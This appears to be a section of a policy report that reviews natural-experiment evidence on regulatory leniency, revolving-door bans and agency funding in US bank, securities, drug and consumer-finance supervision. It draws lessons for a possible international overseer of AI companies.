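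This looks like Merton's goal displacement inside the safeguard, since a good score had become more important than correct decisions. King County used disagreements between inspectors to decide what to teach, so inspectors had less reason to hide them. A guardian body that wants a second reviewer to find mistakes should probably not grade itself by the number found.

### Bank supervisors taking turns

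Food inspectors and patent examiners work under one employer's rules, but state-chartered American banks answer to two supervisors, one employed by the state and one by the federal government. The Riegle Act of 1994 led the two to alternate examinations, which take place every 12 months, or every 18 for small banks.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rota as a natural experiment, with confidential ratings from 1996 to 2010. Supervisors are usually difficult to compare because banks can choose between them by changing their charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to a different federal regulator in 2007 after its existing ones had become more critical. If a lenient supervisor ends up with weak banks this way, its ratings may look harsh.

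The rota removes most of this problem, because both supervisors examine the same banks and take turns on a fixed schedule. A bank's health will vary from year to year, but there is no reason for it to be worse every time the federal examiners arrive. A consistent difference in ratings over many banks and years must therefore come from the supervisors. The difference barely changed when Agarwal and colleagues accounted for each bank's size, profits and capital, which supports this conclusion.

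Federal and state supervisors rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), covering capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk. Federal supervisors made 62 percent of the downgrades and state supervisors 38 percent. Agarwal and colleagues call this almost twice as many, but the ratio is about 1.6. The Federal Reserve made 73 percent of the downgrades at the banks it shared with the states. The gap between federal and state supervisors was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

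State supervisors also reversed much of the federal downgrading. Among banks that federal supervisors examined first, the average rating worsened by about 0.07 points after that examination, then improved by about 0.05 after the state's. These averages include many banks whose rating did not change, but they suggest that when a strict reviewer does only every second review, the other reviewer can reverse most of its effect.

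Turns under a federal supervisor led banks to hold more capital and to report lower profits and more bad loans, although their lending grew at the same rate. The extra bad loans were probably losses that the banks had been slow to admit. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that supervisors play an important part in making troubled banks recognise losses, and that they foresee most failures accurately. But some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners arrived, so part of the effect came from anticipating the change of supervisor.

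The rota has limits as an experiment. It covers only banks that scored 1 or 2 at their last examination, which leaves out those already in serious trouble. Federal examiners may also have marked a bank down early because they expected the state to be lenient next time. If so, the gap measures how federal and state examiners behave when they share a bank, and each might behave differently as a bank's only examiner.

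### Whether the lenient supervisors did harm

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the states were too soft. The gap in ratings alone does not establish this, but part of their evidence is that the gap was larger in states where more banks failed and where the government recovered less from selling failed banks' assets. A bank was also 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank" later if federal supervisors had been harsher than the state by one standard deviation more than usual.

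That last result is weaker than it looks because a problem bank is one with a rating of 4 or 5, so the same supervisors produced both the warning and the outcome. Actual failures were too rare for a test on individual banks. The comparison between states uses real failures, but the rota does not make it causal, because a state with a collapsing property market could have both more failures and more forgiving supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they cannot prove cause here. The evidence still suggests that state leniency delayed repairs, since several different measures of damage fit that explanation.

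Two of the three explanations they tested for the leniency were concern for the local economy and a lack of skill or money. Relative to federal supervisors, state supervisors became about 50 percent more lenient when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and about 20 percent more lenient after a similar fall in house price growth. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.

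The third was corruption, including the hope of a job in banking. Measures of corruption in each state, such as convictions of officials, did not predict leniency. The researchers also collected examiners' CVs from a networking website and found that fewer examiners in the more lenient states had gone on to jobs in finance, the opposite of what a simple revolving-door theory predicts. Agarwal and colleagues took this to mean that lenient states had weaker examiners whom banks did not want to hire.

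That reading is plausible, but the measure cannot separate two opposing effects. Skilled examiners may be stricter and also find better jobs, which could hide some favours by examiners who hope to be hired. State supervisors were also softer on large banks, which pay them higher fees, employ more local people and are harder to understand, and any of the three could explain the leniency. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had said that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. Their conclusion on capture later changed, which is a reason to trust it less than the gap in ratings.

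If concern for local jobs is the main cause, state supervisors were serving a real public interest other than bank safety. They did so most when the economy was weak, which is when hidden losses are most dangerous. The leniency lasted through the 15 years of the study, so it would count as mission drift if the states had once been stricter. The data cannot show whether they had been, because the rota only allows a comparison between the two supervisors, not with how either behaved in the past.

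### Two supervisors at the same time

The start of the rota gives some evidence that a second supervisor slows leniency rather than only exposing it. Before the rota, a state-chartered bank faced both supervisors in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues tracked banks for two years before and two years after the change and compared them with similar banks whose supervision stayed the same. Once the supervisors began to alternate, ratings became more generous and banks reported fewer bad loans, so the constant presence of federal examiners had probably held leniency back.

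This does not show that two supervisors are better than one. The rota halved the number of federal examinations, so a strict supervisor working alone every year might have done just as well. Overlapping supervisors can also hinder each other. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008. Congressional investigators blamed much of the failure on late action, which they traced to inconsistent oversight by two federal agencies.

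The theoretical case for having two agencies share bank supervision is that a bank must then win over both. Fraccaroli examined this in a Bank of England working paper that covers 116 countries from 1970 to 2016 and leaves out the United States as a special case. In some of these countries the central bank supervises banks, in others a separate agency does, and in a third group the two share the task. Fraccaroli measured bank health by the share of loans that were bad.

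The choice between these models made no significant difference by itself. Shared supervision was associated with fewer bad loans in countries with poor scores for corruption, but made no clear difference where corruption was low. This fits the theory, because a second supervisor offers little protection against capture where capture is rare. It may also explain why sharing looks helpful in this study and harmful in the American one, where Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of corruption.

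Fraccaroli presents the result as a correlation. A banking crisis can lead a government to change its supervisors, which would confuse cause and effect, but such changes are so rare that the distortion may be small. Their rarity also means that most of the evidence comes from a handful of reforms. The corruption scores measure how corrupt people believe a country is as a whole, so they are weak evidence about its bank supervisors.

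The Federal Reserve plans to rely more on the states. Starling Insights' *US State Supervisors Optimistic about Supervisory Reforms* (2026) describes an October memo from the Fed's supervisory arm that gives state examinations more weight. State supervisors have welcomed the change. In National Mortgage News' *State regulators optimistic about shift in bank supervision*, the consultant Mayra Rodriguez Valladares calls it potentially "dangerous" because state examiners may miss problems. The rota study suggests a different danger, that state examiners will notice problems but treat them leniently. If so, ratings should become more generous first in states where unemployment is rising.

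## Natural experiments on cooling-off periods

The evidence from rotating American bank supervisors does not show whether officials who hope for a job in industry treat it leniently. Comparing officials who later join industry with those who stay cannot answer this, because firms may hire people who were already friendly to them. A better test needs a rule that makes outside jobs less valuable to some officials but not to similar colleagues. A cooling-off period in US federal law comes close, because it applies only to officials above a certain salary.

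### The federal rule

Section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code, which dates from 1962, limits what former federal officials may do for private clients. Parts of it apply to all former officials. For example, they may never contact their old agency on a client's behalf about a matter they worked on personally.

Senior employees face two further bans for a year after they leave. They may not contact their former agency on a client's behalf about any official matter, even one that began after they left, and they may not represent or advise foreign entities. An employee counts as senior once base pay, excluding bonuses and local supplements, reaches 86.5 percent of the second-highest rate for top federal appointees, a threshold of $172,400 in 2021. A wilful breach carries up to five years in prison.

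*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) gives the example of a lawyer who leaves the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, for a firm that defends clients against it. For a year she may not write to her former colleagues or attend the firm's meetings with them. She may still advise the partner who speaks to them and discuss SEC business with members of Congress. The rule allows former officials to take such jobs but delays some of what they can offer an employer.

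### Holding pay below the threshold

Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained federal payroll data for 2004 to 2021. The 22 million "employees" in their abstract are actually records, each covering one employee in one year. They could follow about 2.85 million people by name. Roughly 2 percent of the records are above the threshold.

If officials care about the ban, some will keep their pay just under the threshold, leaving more people than expected just below it and fewer just above. Economists call this bunching. Without it, the number of people at each salary would change smoothly across the threshold. Suppose that, given an agency's general pay pattern, we would expect 100 people to earn slightly less than the threshold and 80 slightly more. If the actual numbers are 140 and 40, then 40 people have apparently held their pay down, or half of those who would otherwise have crossed the threshold.

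To estimate the expected pattern, Kalmenovitz and colleagues sorted salaries into $1,000 bands and fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold. They allowed for the usual clusters at the top of each pay grade, where staff wait for promotion. They then widened the gap above the threshold until the number of people missing from it matched the surplus below. The width of the gap shows how much pay an official will give up to avoid the ban, and the share of people missing from it shows how many respond.

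The October 2023 draft reports statistically significant bunching in 33 of 166 agencies. On average across those 33 agencies, the official only just willing to stay below the threshold gave up $6,388 a year, and 49.8 percent of officials responded. Xiao's website lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*.

The pay cut equals 7.4 percent of the average salary in those agencies, but only about 3.5 percent of pay for people near the threshold, who earn about twice the average. The 49 percent who respond are a share of the people who would otherwise earn slightly more than the threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), a summary for general readers by the same three economists, instead describes them as 49 percent of the agencies' personnel. Only 4.3 percent of traceable employees in the 33 agencies ever had salaries within $5,000 below the threshold.

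The estimates also changed considerably between drafts. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) reports the figures that Kalmenovitz presented that April, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues circulated another version in July.

| Draft | Agencies with bunching | Officials who respond | Pay given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 13 | 32% | $4,000 |
| July 2023 | 35 | 31% | $11,000 |
| October 2023 | 33 | 49.8% | $6,388 |

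The National Institutes of Health was among the bunching agencies in July but not in October. There is therefore stronger evidence that bunching occurs than there is about its size or exactly which agencies show it.

Several checks suggest that the bunching is deliberate. When Kalmenovitz and colleagues repeated the test at a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed significant bunching. People just below the real threshold had received nearly 30 percent more promotions than colleagues in a similar pay range, so they were not weak performers who had got stuck there. But they took fewer promotions and smaller rises as they approached the threshold. Those who left government were also more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists, although fewer than one in 200 of them did so.

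The agencies that showed bunching include the main financial regulators, such as the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, which guard against physical harm, showed no significant bunching. Their staff may still want jobs in industry. For instance, a scientist whom a drug company would hire for laboratory skill loses little from a one-year ban on contacting the agency.

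### What happened at the SEC

The SEC provides the strongest evidence because its staff were exempt from the senior-employee bans for about ten years. The exemption began in 2003, when a new pay system would have pushed many of them over the pay threshold for the bans. Project On Government Oversight's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) reports that from 2001 through 2010, more than 400 former SEC employees filed almost 2,000 notices that they planned to represent someone before the agency. They had to file these notices only for the first two years after leaving.

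The agency asked in 2013 to end the exemption, and the bans took effect in April 2014. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found no significant bunching below the pay threshold at the SEC before the change and a great deal after it. Among enforcement lawyers within $5,000 of the threshold, the share below it rose from 64 to 94 percent. The agency and the threshold stayed the same, so the ban is the most likely cause. Officials evidently give up pay to keep access to their old agency after they leave.

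It is harder to tell whether the prospect of an outside job also makes them lenient. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared SEC lawyers just above and just below the line from 2010 to 2017. Before 2014, the two groups brought cases about equally often. Afterwards, lawyers above the line were about 35 percentage points more likely to file a case in a given year than those below it in the same office. This gap is large because only about a third of the lawyers in the sample filed a case in a typical year. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the ban made lawyers stricter by reducing what they could gain from leniency.

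The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. In the simplest comparison, lawyers above the line filed about as often as before, and the gap opened because those below it filed less. The lawyers also chose their side of the line once the ban applied. The few who crossed it after 2014 may never have planned to leave and may always have brought many cases. If so, the ban would have sorted the lawyers into two groups without changing how any of them worked. The regressions account for each lawyer's office and length of service but do not compare lawyers with their own earlier records.

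The comparison between agencies shows only a correlation. Agencies with bunching had about 15 percent fewer paperwork regulations than the others, or roughly nine fewer each, and companies spent 2.1 million fewer hours a month complying with them. But the comparison does not adjust for what the agencies do, and a body that oversees farm lenders needs fewer rules than one that oversees all industrial pollution. In their July draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge that whatever leads an agency's staff to bunch could itself reduce the regulatory burden.

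Agencies with bunching also tended to be more independent. More of them could write rules without White House review, bring their own lawsuits and manage their own budgets. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cannot tell whether the bunching or the independence came first. Officials whose decisions nobody can overrule may be worth more to future employers. If so, a guardian body that becomes more independent of politicians also needs more protection from industry.

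### Whether job prospects make officials lenient or strict

The hope of an outside job should make officials lenient if firms reward favours. Economists use the term "regulatory schooling" for the alternative account, in which firms reward skill and the same hope makes officials strict.

Patent examiners fit the first account. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), whose work Kalmenovitz and colleagues review, found that examiners grant more patents to firms that later hire them. Federal prosecutors seem to behave similarly. Miller and Curry (2026) found that prosecutors who later left for private practice were more lenient toward corporate defendants than those who stayed, most clearly in cases involving large law firms.

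Other studies of financial regulators favour the second account. DeHaan and co-authors (2015) found that aggressive SEC trial lawyers were more likely to get private-sector jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more people moved between bank supervision and the private sector when enforcement was intense, which suggests that employers were paying for knowledge of the rules. The study of the rotation found that bank examiners from lenient states were less likely to move into finance.

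Shive and Forster, in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found little sign that financial firms received lower fines or less regulatory attention in the two years before and after hiring a former regulator. They could count only public enforcement actions, so their data would miss any favour given during a confidential examination.

Kalmenovitz has published evidence on both sides. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025), in *Navigating the Revolving Door*, traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who had moved between the public and private sectors issued more regulation and enforced it more strictly than their peers. This does not directly contradict the bunching study, because people who move between sectors may be more active than their colleagues but still more lenient than they would have been if they had no prospect of an outside job.

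Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the work. A patent examiner decides whether one company gets something valuable, and that company can see who granted it. Every law firm in the city can see a trial lawyer's skill. If so, officials who issue approvals to individual firms face the greater temptation, and nuclear and drug regulators issue many such approvals. The prosecutors don't fit the pattern, because they were lenient even though they also work in open court. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) draws on data about 6,430 directors and executives at large American companies and argues that the rules should vary with the circumstances.

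Strictness does not prove loyalty to the mission either. *Revolving Door*, a law review article, proposes that officials may try to expand the market for their own expertise. A lawyer who can explain complicated rules earns more after leaving if there are more of them. Duchin and colleagues found that officials who moved between sectors also managed more complex regulations, which fits this idea as well as diligence. In a guardian body, such behavior would be drift toward the interests of its own staff, and a researcher who measured only strictness would record it as good performance.

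### What a longer ban would do

To predict the effects of other rules, Kalmenovitz and colleagues built a model of an official's career. In its simplest form, the share of salary that an official will give up to avoid the ban is

λθτ / (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of an outside offer, θ is how attractive an outside job is relative to the present one, τ is the share of outside earnings lost to the ban, r is the rate at which the official discounts future income, and μ is the yearly growth in pay. An official who leaves at 40 and would work until 65 loses one year out of 25, so τ is 4 percent. If λ is 10 percent, θ is 1 and r − μ is 6 percent, the official will give up about 6.7 percent of salary, or roughly $11,500 at the 2021 threshold.

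In the full model, leniency raises an official's outside pay but risks punishment. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used the model to simulate three changes.

| Change | Effect on leniency | Effect on the number of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban instead of one | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| No ban | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Leniency costs officials twice as much | −50% | −4.1% |

The ban has little effect in the model because a year is a small part of a career and because officials can avoid the ban by staying below the threshold. A two-year ban would nearly double the pay they are willing to give up to stay below it. At the SEC, it would even raise leniency by 0.4 percent, since officials who have given up more pay have more reason to make the outside job worthwhile. The drafts differ here too, as Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated in an early abstract that a two-year ban would reduce leniency by 2.7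 percent.

The 50 percent fall in the last row follows almost entirely from the form of the model, in which the reward for leniency rises in a straight line and the cost rises with the square of leniency. In any model built that way, doubling the cost cuts leniency by about half. The figure is therefore little guide to how real officials would respond to closer monitoring, and weak evidence for monitoring them instead of restricting their later jobs.

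The evidence on evasion is firmer because it comes from observed behaviour. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest restrictions that tighten gradually as pay rises, so that no single pay threshold triggers the whole ban. A guardian body could also tie the ban to an official's duties, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation does for senior examiners. This is harder to evade because an examiner can turn down a promotion to stay below a pay threshold but can hardly avoid examining banks.

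Employers can also get around a ban. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite a study by Cain and Drutman (2014) of a 2007 law that imposed a one-year ban on some congressional staff. Fewer of the staff it covered became lobbyists, but demand rose for staff it did not cover. Strickland (2020) found that longer cooling-off periods for state legislators did not significantly reduce the share who became lobbyists.

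### The cost in recruits

The usual objection to cooling-off periods is that able people will not take a job that limits their next one. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners*, compared the commissioners who regulate electricity and other utilities in American states with and without revolving-door laws. Commissioners in states with the laws were less likely to move to the private sector afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The laws may not explain the whole difference, because states that pass them may differ in other ways. For instance, a scandal may have already put good candidates off.

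Law and Long (2012) later studied how the laws affected the public. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, the laws lowered electricity prices for industrial customers for a time but had no effect on prices for households or shops. If commissioners had been doing favours for power companies, that is a modest gain to weigh against the loss of expertise.

Evidence from elected officials also suggests that bans deter people from seeking office. States adopted restrictions on former legislators in different years, so *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, by Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, compares states that had just adopted a law with states that had not. Fewer new candidates entered politics where the laws applied. A Cato Institute research brief on the same project counts 39 states with such laws by March 2025 and notes that the laws may also encourage incumbents to stay. That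 could be a drawback in a legislature but useful in a technical agency, where experience takes years to build.

Agencies have trouble keeping able staff even without strict bans. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found, according to PBS, that the best-educated bank regulators left soonest and that the average stay had shrunk over 25 years. They doubt that the revolving door is the main cause of weak regulation.

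The simulated 0.13 percent drop in recruitment under a two-year ban does not answer this objection. That figure measures the number of recruits, not their quality, and it depends on an assumption about how recruits respond to lifetime pay. It also applies to a mild rule that most federal employees never earn enough to trigger. An outright ban on working in the industry for several years would cost recruits far more, especially at a body that needs specialists from a small and highly paid field, as an overseer of AI companies would.

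## Natural experiments on funding by fees, levies and appropriations

A guardian body that competes with industry for specialists needs enough money to pay them, and where that money comes from can put pressure on the body. Insulated funding involves four choices: who pays, who sets the amount, what conditions come with the money, and whether the payer can move to another regulator. Bodies funded by fees or levies can differ widely on the last three.

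| Body | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Main condition | Can the payer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug reviewers | Companies that apply for approval, alongside taxpayers | Congress, in a law it renews every five years | Finish most reviews by a deadline | Only by giving up the American market |
| US national bank supervisor | National banks | The supervisor | None on its decisions | Yes, by taking a state charter |
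| US consumer finance bureau | The central bank | The bureau's director, up to a legal cap | The sum must be "reasonably necessary" | No |
| US nuclear regulator | Reactor operators and other licensees | Congress, every year | Recover nearly all spending from fees | Only by closing or building abroad |
| International nuclear inspectorate | Member states | Member states jointly | Members far behind on payments lose their vote | Yes, by withdrawing |

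American drug fees provide the best evidence, because Congress introduced them on a known date and the deadline that came with them later changed.

### Drug reviews against the clock

Until 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale in the United States, faced no time limit on its reviews. By the late 1980s a review took about 2.6 years, according to a study cited in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* by Grabowski and Wang. AIDS activists were among those who demanded quicker access to new drugs.

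The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay a fee with each application and reserved the money for drug reviews. The fee had reached $573,500 by 2004. In return, the FDA agreed to finish 90 percent of its reviews on time. It had six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant advance on existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest. After the law was first renewed in 1997, the twelve-month limit fell to ten. If the agency missed these targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

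In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined how the FDA's review deadlines changed the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. Under the six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in month six as in month four, then fell to about a twelfth of its month-six level by month eight. Before 1992, approval had been less likely in month six than in month four or month eight.

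For standard drugs, approvals clustered in month twelve under the twelve-month deadline and in month ten under the ten-month one. Because the peak moved with the deadline, an office routine tied to one particular month can hardly explain it.

Carpenter and colleagues then examined 337 drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 to 2007. Compared with drugs approved earlier or later, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had about 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons and about 3.3 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. They also led to more safety alerts.

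Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate for them is very imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for black-box warnings. The evidence that last-minute approvals did worse is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much worse they did.

The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which took even longer to review. This weakens the objection that drugs approved just before the deadline were difficult ones that needed longer reviews. Carpenter and colleagues also adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, and they got similar results when they matched last-minute approvals with comparable drugs. They accept that a hidden difference between the groups could still explain part of the result.

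FDA officials disputed an earlier version of the finding, which Carpenter published with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in 2008. Because there were so few withdrawals, reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the estimate considerably. The 2012 study covers a longer period and uses several measures of safety, so it depends less on any single drug. The FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly in spring 2008.

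### Why total withdrawals did not rise

Grabowski and Wang cite three studies from 2005, one of them by the FDA's own drug centre, that found no increase after 1992 in the share of new drugs withdrawn. One might expect an increase if last-minute approvals were more dangerous. Grabowski and Wang's own study counted the serious side effects reported in the year of launch and the next two years for drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002. It found no link between the number of these reports and the length of the FDA's review, after allowing for a drug's novelty, how long it had already been on sale abroad and other factors. They also review Olson (2002), which found that faster reviews between 1990 and 1995 were associated with a greater number of serious reactions.

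The unchanged overall withdrawal rate is compatible with the findings on last-minute approvals. The fees paid for more reviewers, which should have improved reviews, but reviewers rushed some reviews at the end to meet the deadline. Suppose that 3 percent of new drugs approved before 1992 were later withdrawn from the market. Suppose also that after 1992, 40 percent of new drugs were approved at the last minute, and that 6 percent of those were withdrawn, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The overall rate would still be 3 percent, but the last-minute drugs would have about six times the odds of withdrawal. Studies of review length can also miss the effect, because a priority drug approved in month six had a short review that may still have been rushed at the end.

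The deadline is a likelier cause of the safety problems than the fee. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that were all approved while fees were in place, so the existence of fees cannot explain why last-minute approvals did worse than the others. Companies also pay the application fee whatever the FDA decides, so the agency earns no more by approving a bad drug. But the fee gave the deadline much of its force, because the agency stood to lose fee money if it was late.

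The damage probably happened in the last stage of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. There is weaker evidence that last-minute approvals were less likely than others to go before a committee, since the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

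The deadlines did speed up reviews, as Congress wanted. Grabowski and Wang report that review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002, and that one of the 2005 studies attributes about two-thirds of the fall to the act. For patients with no other treatment, getting a drug ten months sooner may be worth some extra risk. A deadline can be a useful remedy for excessive caution, but lawmakers do not have to tie a regulator's income to it. They could instead require a public explanation for each late decision, which would leave officials freer to spend another month reviewing a worrying drug.

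The drug industry got faster reviews in exchange for its fees, as the theory of levies predicts, but Congress agreed to that openly. The unchanged rate of withdrawals is mild evidence against a broader collapse in standards.

### Banks that can change supervisor

Unlike a drug company, which cannot take its application to a rival American regulator, a bank can change its supervisor by changing its charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter, while state and federal supervisors take turns examining banks with a state charter.

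*Challenges to the Dual Banking System* (Blair and Kushmeider 2006) reports that the OCC received about 99 percent of its money from charges on national banks in 2004. State-chartered banks pay their state for supervision, but their federal supervisors examine them free of charge. A national charter therefore generally costs more than a state charter for a bank of the same size. This price difference mattered less when the two charters gave banks very different powers, but those powers had become more similar by the 1990s.

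In 1994, 28 national banks switched to state charters, and 15 more did so in 1995. The OCC responded by cutting its fees several times, especially for the largest banks, and by suspending increases for inflation. When it restored those increases in 2001, it applied them only to the first $20 billion of a bank's assets. A year later it introduced a minimum charge that raised fees for the smallest banks by at least 64 percent.

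Under the OCC's 2004 fee scale, a bank with $100 million in assets paid about $223 per million dollars of assets every six months, while one with $100 billion paid about $42. Some of that gap may be fair, since a bank a thousand times larger does not need a thousand times as many examiners. But the larger bank brought in about $8.5 million a year, 190 times as much as the smaller one, so the OCC had far more to lose if the larger bank left.

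The competition affected rules as well as fees. Blair and Kushmeider say it led the OCC to assert, in a January 2004 regulation, that national banks were exempt from certain state laws, including some on lending. The OCC said its aim was to let national banks plan and operate efficiently.

This evidence does not prove that banks' freedom to leave a supervisor made examinations more lenient. Blair and Kushmeider warn that competition over costs could weaken supervision, but they do not measure whether it did. They were economists at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a federal supervisor with its own interest in any reform of who pays for examinations. State supervisors' leniency toward large banks, which pay them higher fees, is consistent with their warning but may have other causes.

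AI companies could exploit the same kind of choice by moving their training runs to a country with a cheaper or more lenient regulator. If all parties to an AI settlement charged the same levy, companies could not save on fees by moving. The parties would still need a common inspection standard, or companies could move to escape stricter inspectors.

### The consumer bureau and its central bank money

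The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, enforces the laws that protect borrowers and other customers of financial firms. Its founders tried to keep it from depending on industry fees or yearly budget votes in Congress. Each quarter, its director asks the Federal Reserve for the sum "reasonably necessary" to do its work. The yearly total cannot exceed a cap, originally 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Congress does not have to approve the transfers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget*.

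Trade associations for payday lenders argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding was unconstitutional because the bureau chose its own budget. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). The majority held that Congress need only name a source of public money and the purpose for which an agency may spend it.

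The lenders had also objected that neither chamber of Congress could any longer cut off the money by doing nothing. This is the main protection insulated funding gives against legislators, because opponents have to pass a new law to stop it.

In 2025 they passed one, which lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 percent. This reduced the maximum for that year by 46 percent, from $823 million to $446 million (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

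A more serious threat came from the bureau's own leadership. The Supreme Court had struck down the director's protection from dismissal in 2020, so the president could now fire the official who requested the bureau's money at will. In February 2025 Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, became acting director and stopped asking for money. The CFPB's *Funds transfer requests* lists no letter to the Federal Reserve between that month and January 2026. The bureau still had unspent money from earlier years, which the law allows it to keep.

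| Quarter | Money received or requested |
|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | $248.9 million |
| April to June 2025 | $0 |
| July to September 2025 | No request |
| October to December 2025 | $0 |
| January to March 2026 | $145 million |
| April to June 2026 | $75.8 million |
| July to September 2026 | $51.7 million |

Most of these amounts come from Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed transfers funds to CFPB for agency operations* (2026), and the last comes from the CFPB's *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (2026). Requests for the year ending September 2026 totaled $272.5 million, about three-fifths of the reduced cap for 2025.

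In November 2025 the Justice Department offered a legal reason for the CFPB not to request funding. The statute lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department read as profits, and the Fed had been making losses since September 2022. Consumer Finance Monitor's *District court refuses to modify preliminary injunction against CFPB* (2025) reports that Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected that reading in December. According to Banking Dive, she noted that the transfers had continued smoothly through the years of losses. American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* reports that Vought then asked for $145 million rather than risk being held in contempt of court.

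Two more courts reached similar conclusions. In March 2026 a federal court in California permanently barred the bureau from relying on the profits argument, according to Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026). In September a court in Oregon held that the acting director must request the necessary money, according to *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026), a press release from the Attorney General's Office of Minnesota, one of the winning states.

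The courts restored some of the money, but the bureau did not return to its former level of activity. Vought requested $75.8 million for the spring of 2026 but wrote that the bureau could manage on much less, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Vought requests $75.8 million for CFPB for 3rd quarter of fiscal year* (2026). GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, an audit published in December 2026, found that the bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It opened one case after announcing its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past.

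The CFPB's staff shrank by almost 40 percent between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirements and voluntary departures. The bureau also planned to cut its workforce by 67 percent, but a judge put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

The bureau says its new priorities reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of its legal powers. Because it announced them, some of the change was an open decision rather than drift. But Congress had lowered the cap without abolishing the bureau's duties, and the courts found the refusal to seek funds unlawful. That refusal is a clear case of political interference. The fall in enforcement is weaker evidence of the effect of money alone, because the leaders who stopped asking for funds also wanted less enforcement.

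The funding rule was weak because it set a maximum but no minimum, and left the request to one official. A fixed, mandatory quarterly payment from the central bank would have closed that gap. A hostile director could still have left the money unspent, so a body with guaranteed income also needs leaders whom the government cannot easily replace.

Outsiders enforced the funding rule through lawsuits brought by the staff union, non-profit groups and a coalition of states, but eleven months still passed between Vought's arrival and his first request for money. An international custodian would need an equivalent way to enforce its funding, such as a tribunal where any party to the agreement could demand payment of the custodian's budget.

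### Reactor fees and member states' shares

The law requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover nearly all of its budget through fees on reactor operators and other licensees. As with the Federal Communications Commission, these fees do not make its income secure, because Congress still votes on the budget each year.

An operator cannot move a working reactor to a different regulator, so the NRC does not have to compete on fees as the OCC does. It can still lose payers when reactors close. Suppose a regulator costs $800 million a year and 100 reactors each pay $8 million. If 20 close and the cost stays the same, the remaining reactors owe $10 million each, and their operators have a stronger reason to lobby for a smaller regulator. Bank mergers similarly leave supervisors with fewer payers, and with larger, more complicated banks to examine. An AI custodian funded by a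 levy might have only a few large companies to charge from the start, so a dispute with one of them could put a large part of its income at risk.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, funds its regular budget through assessed contributions from its members, based largely on the size of their economies. This avoids dependence on company fees but leaves the inspectors dependent on governments whose nuclear sites they may inspect. A government that dislikes their work can pay late and remain a member.

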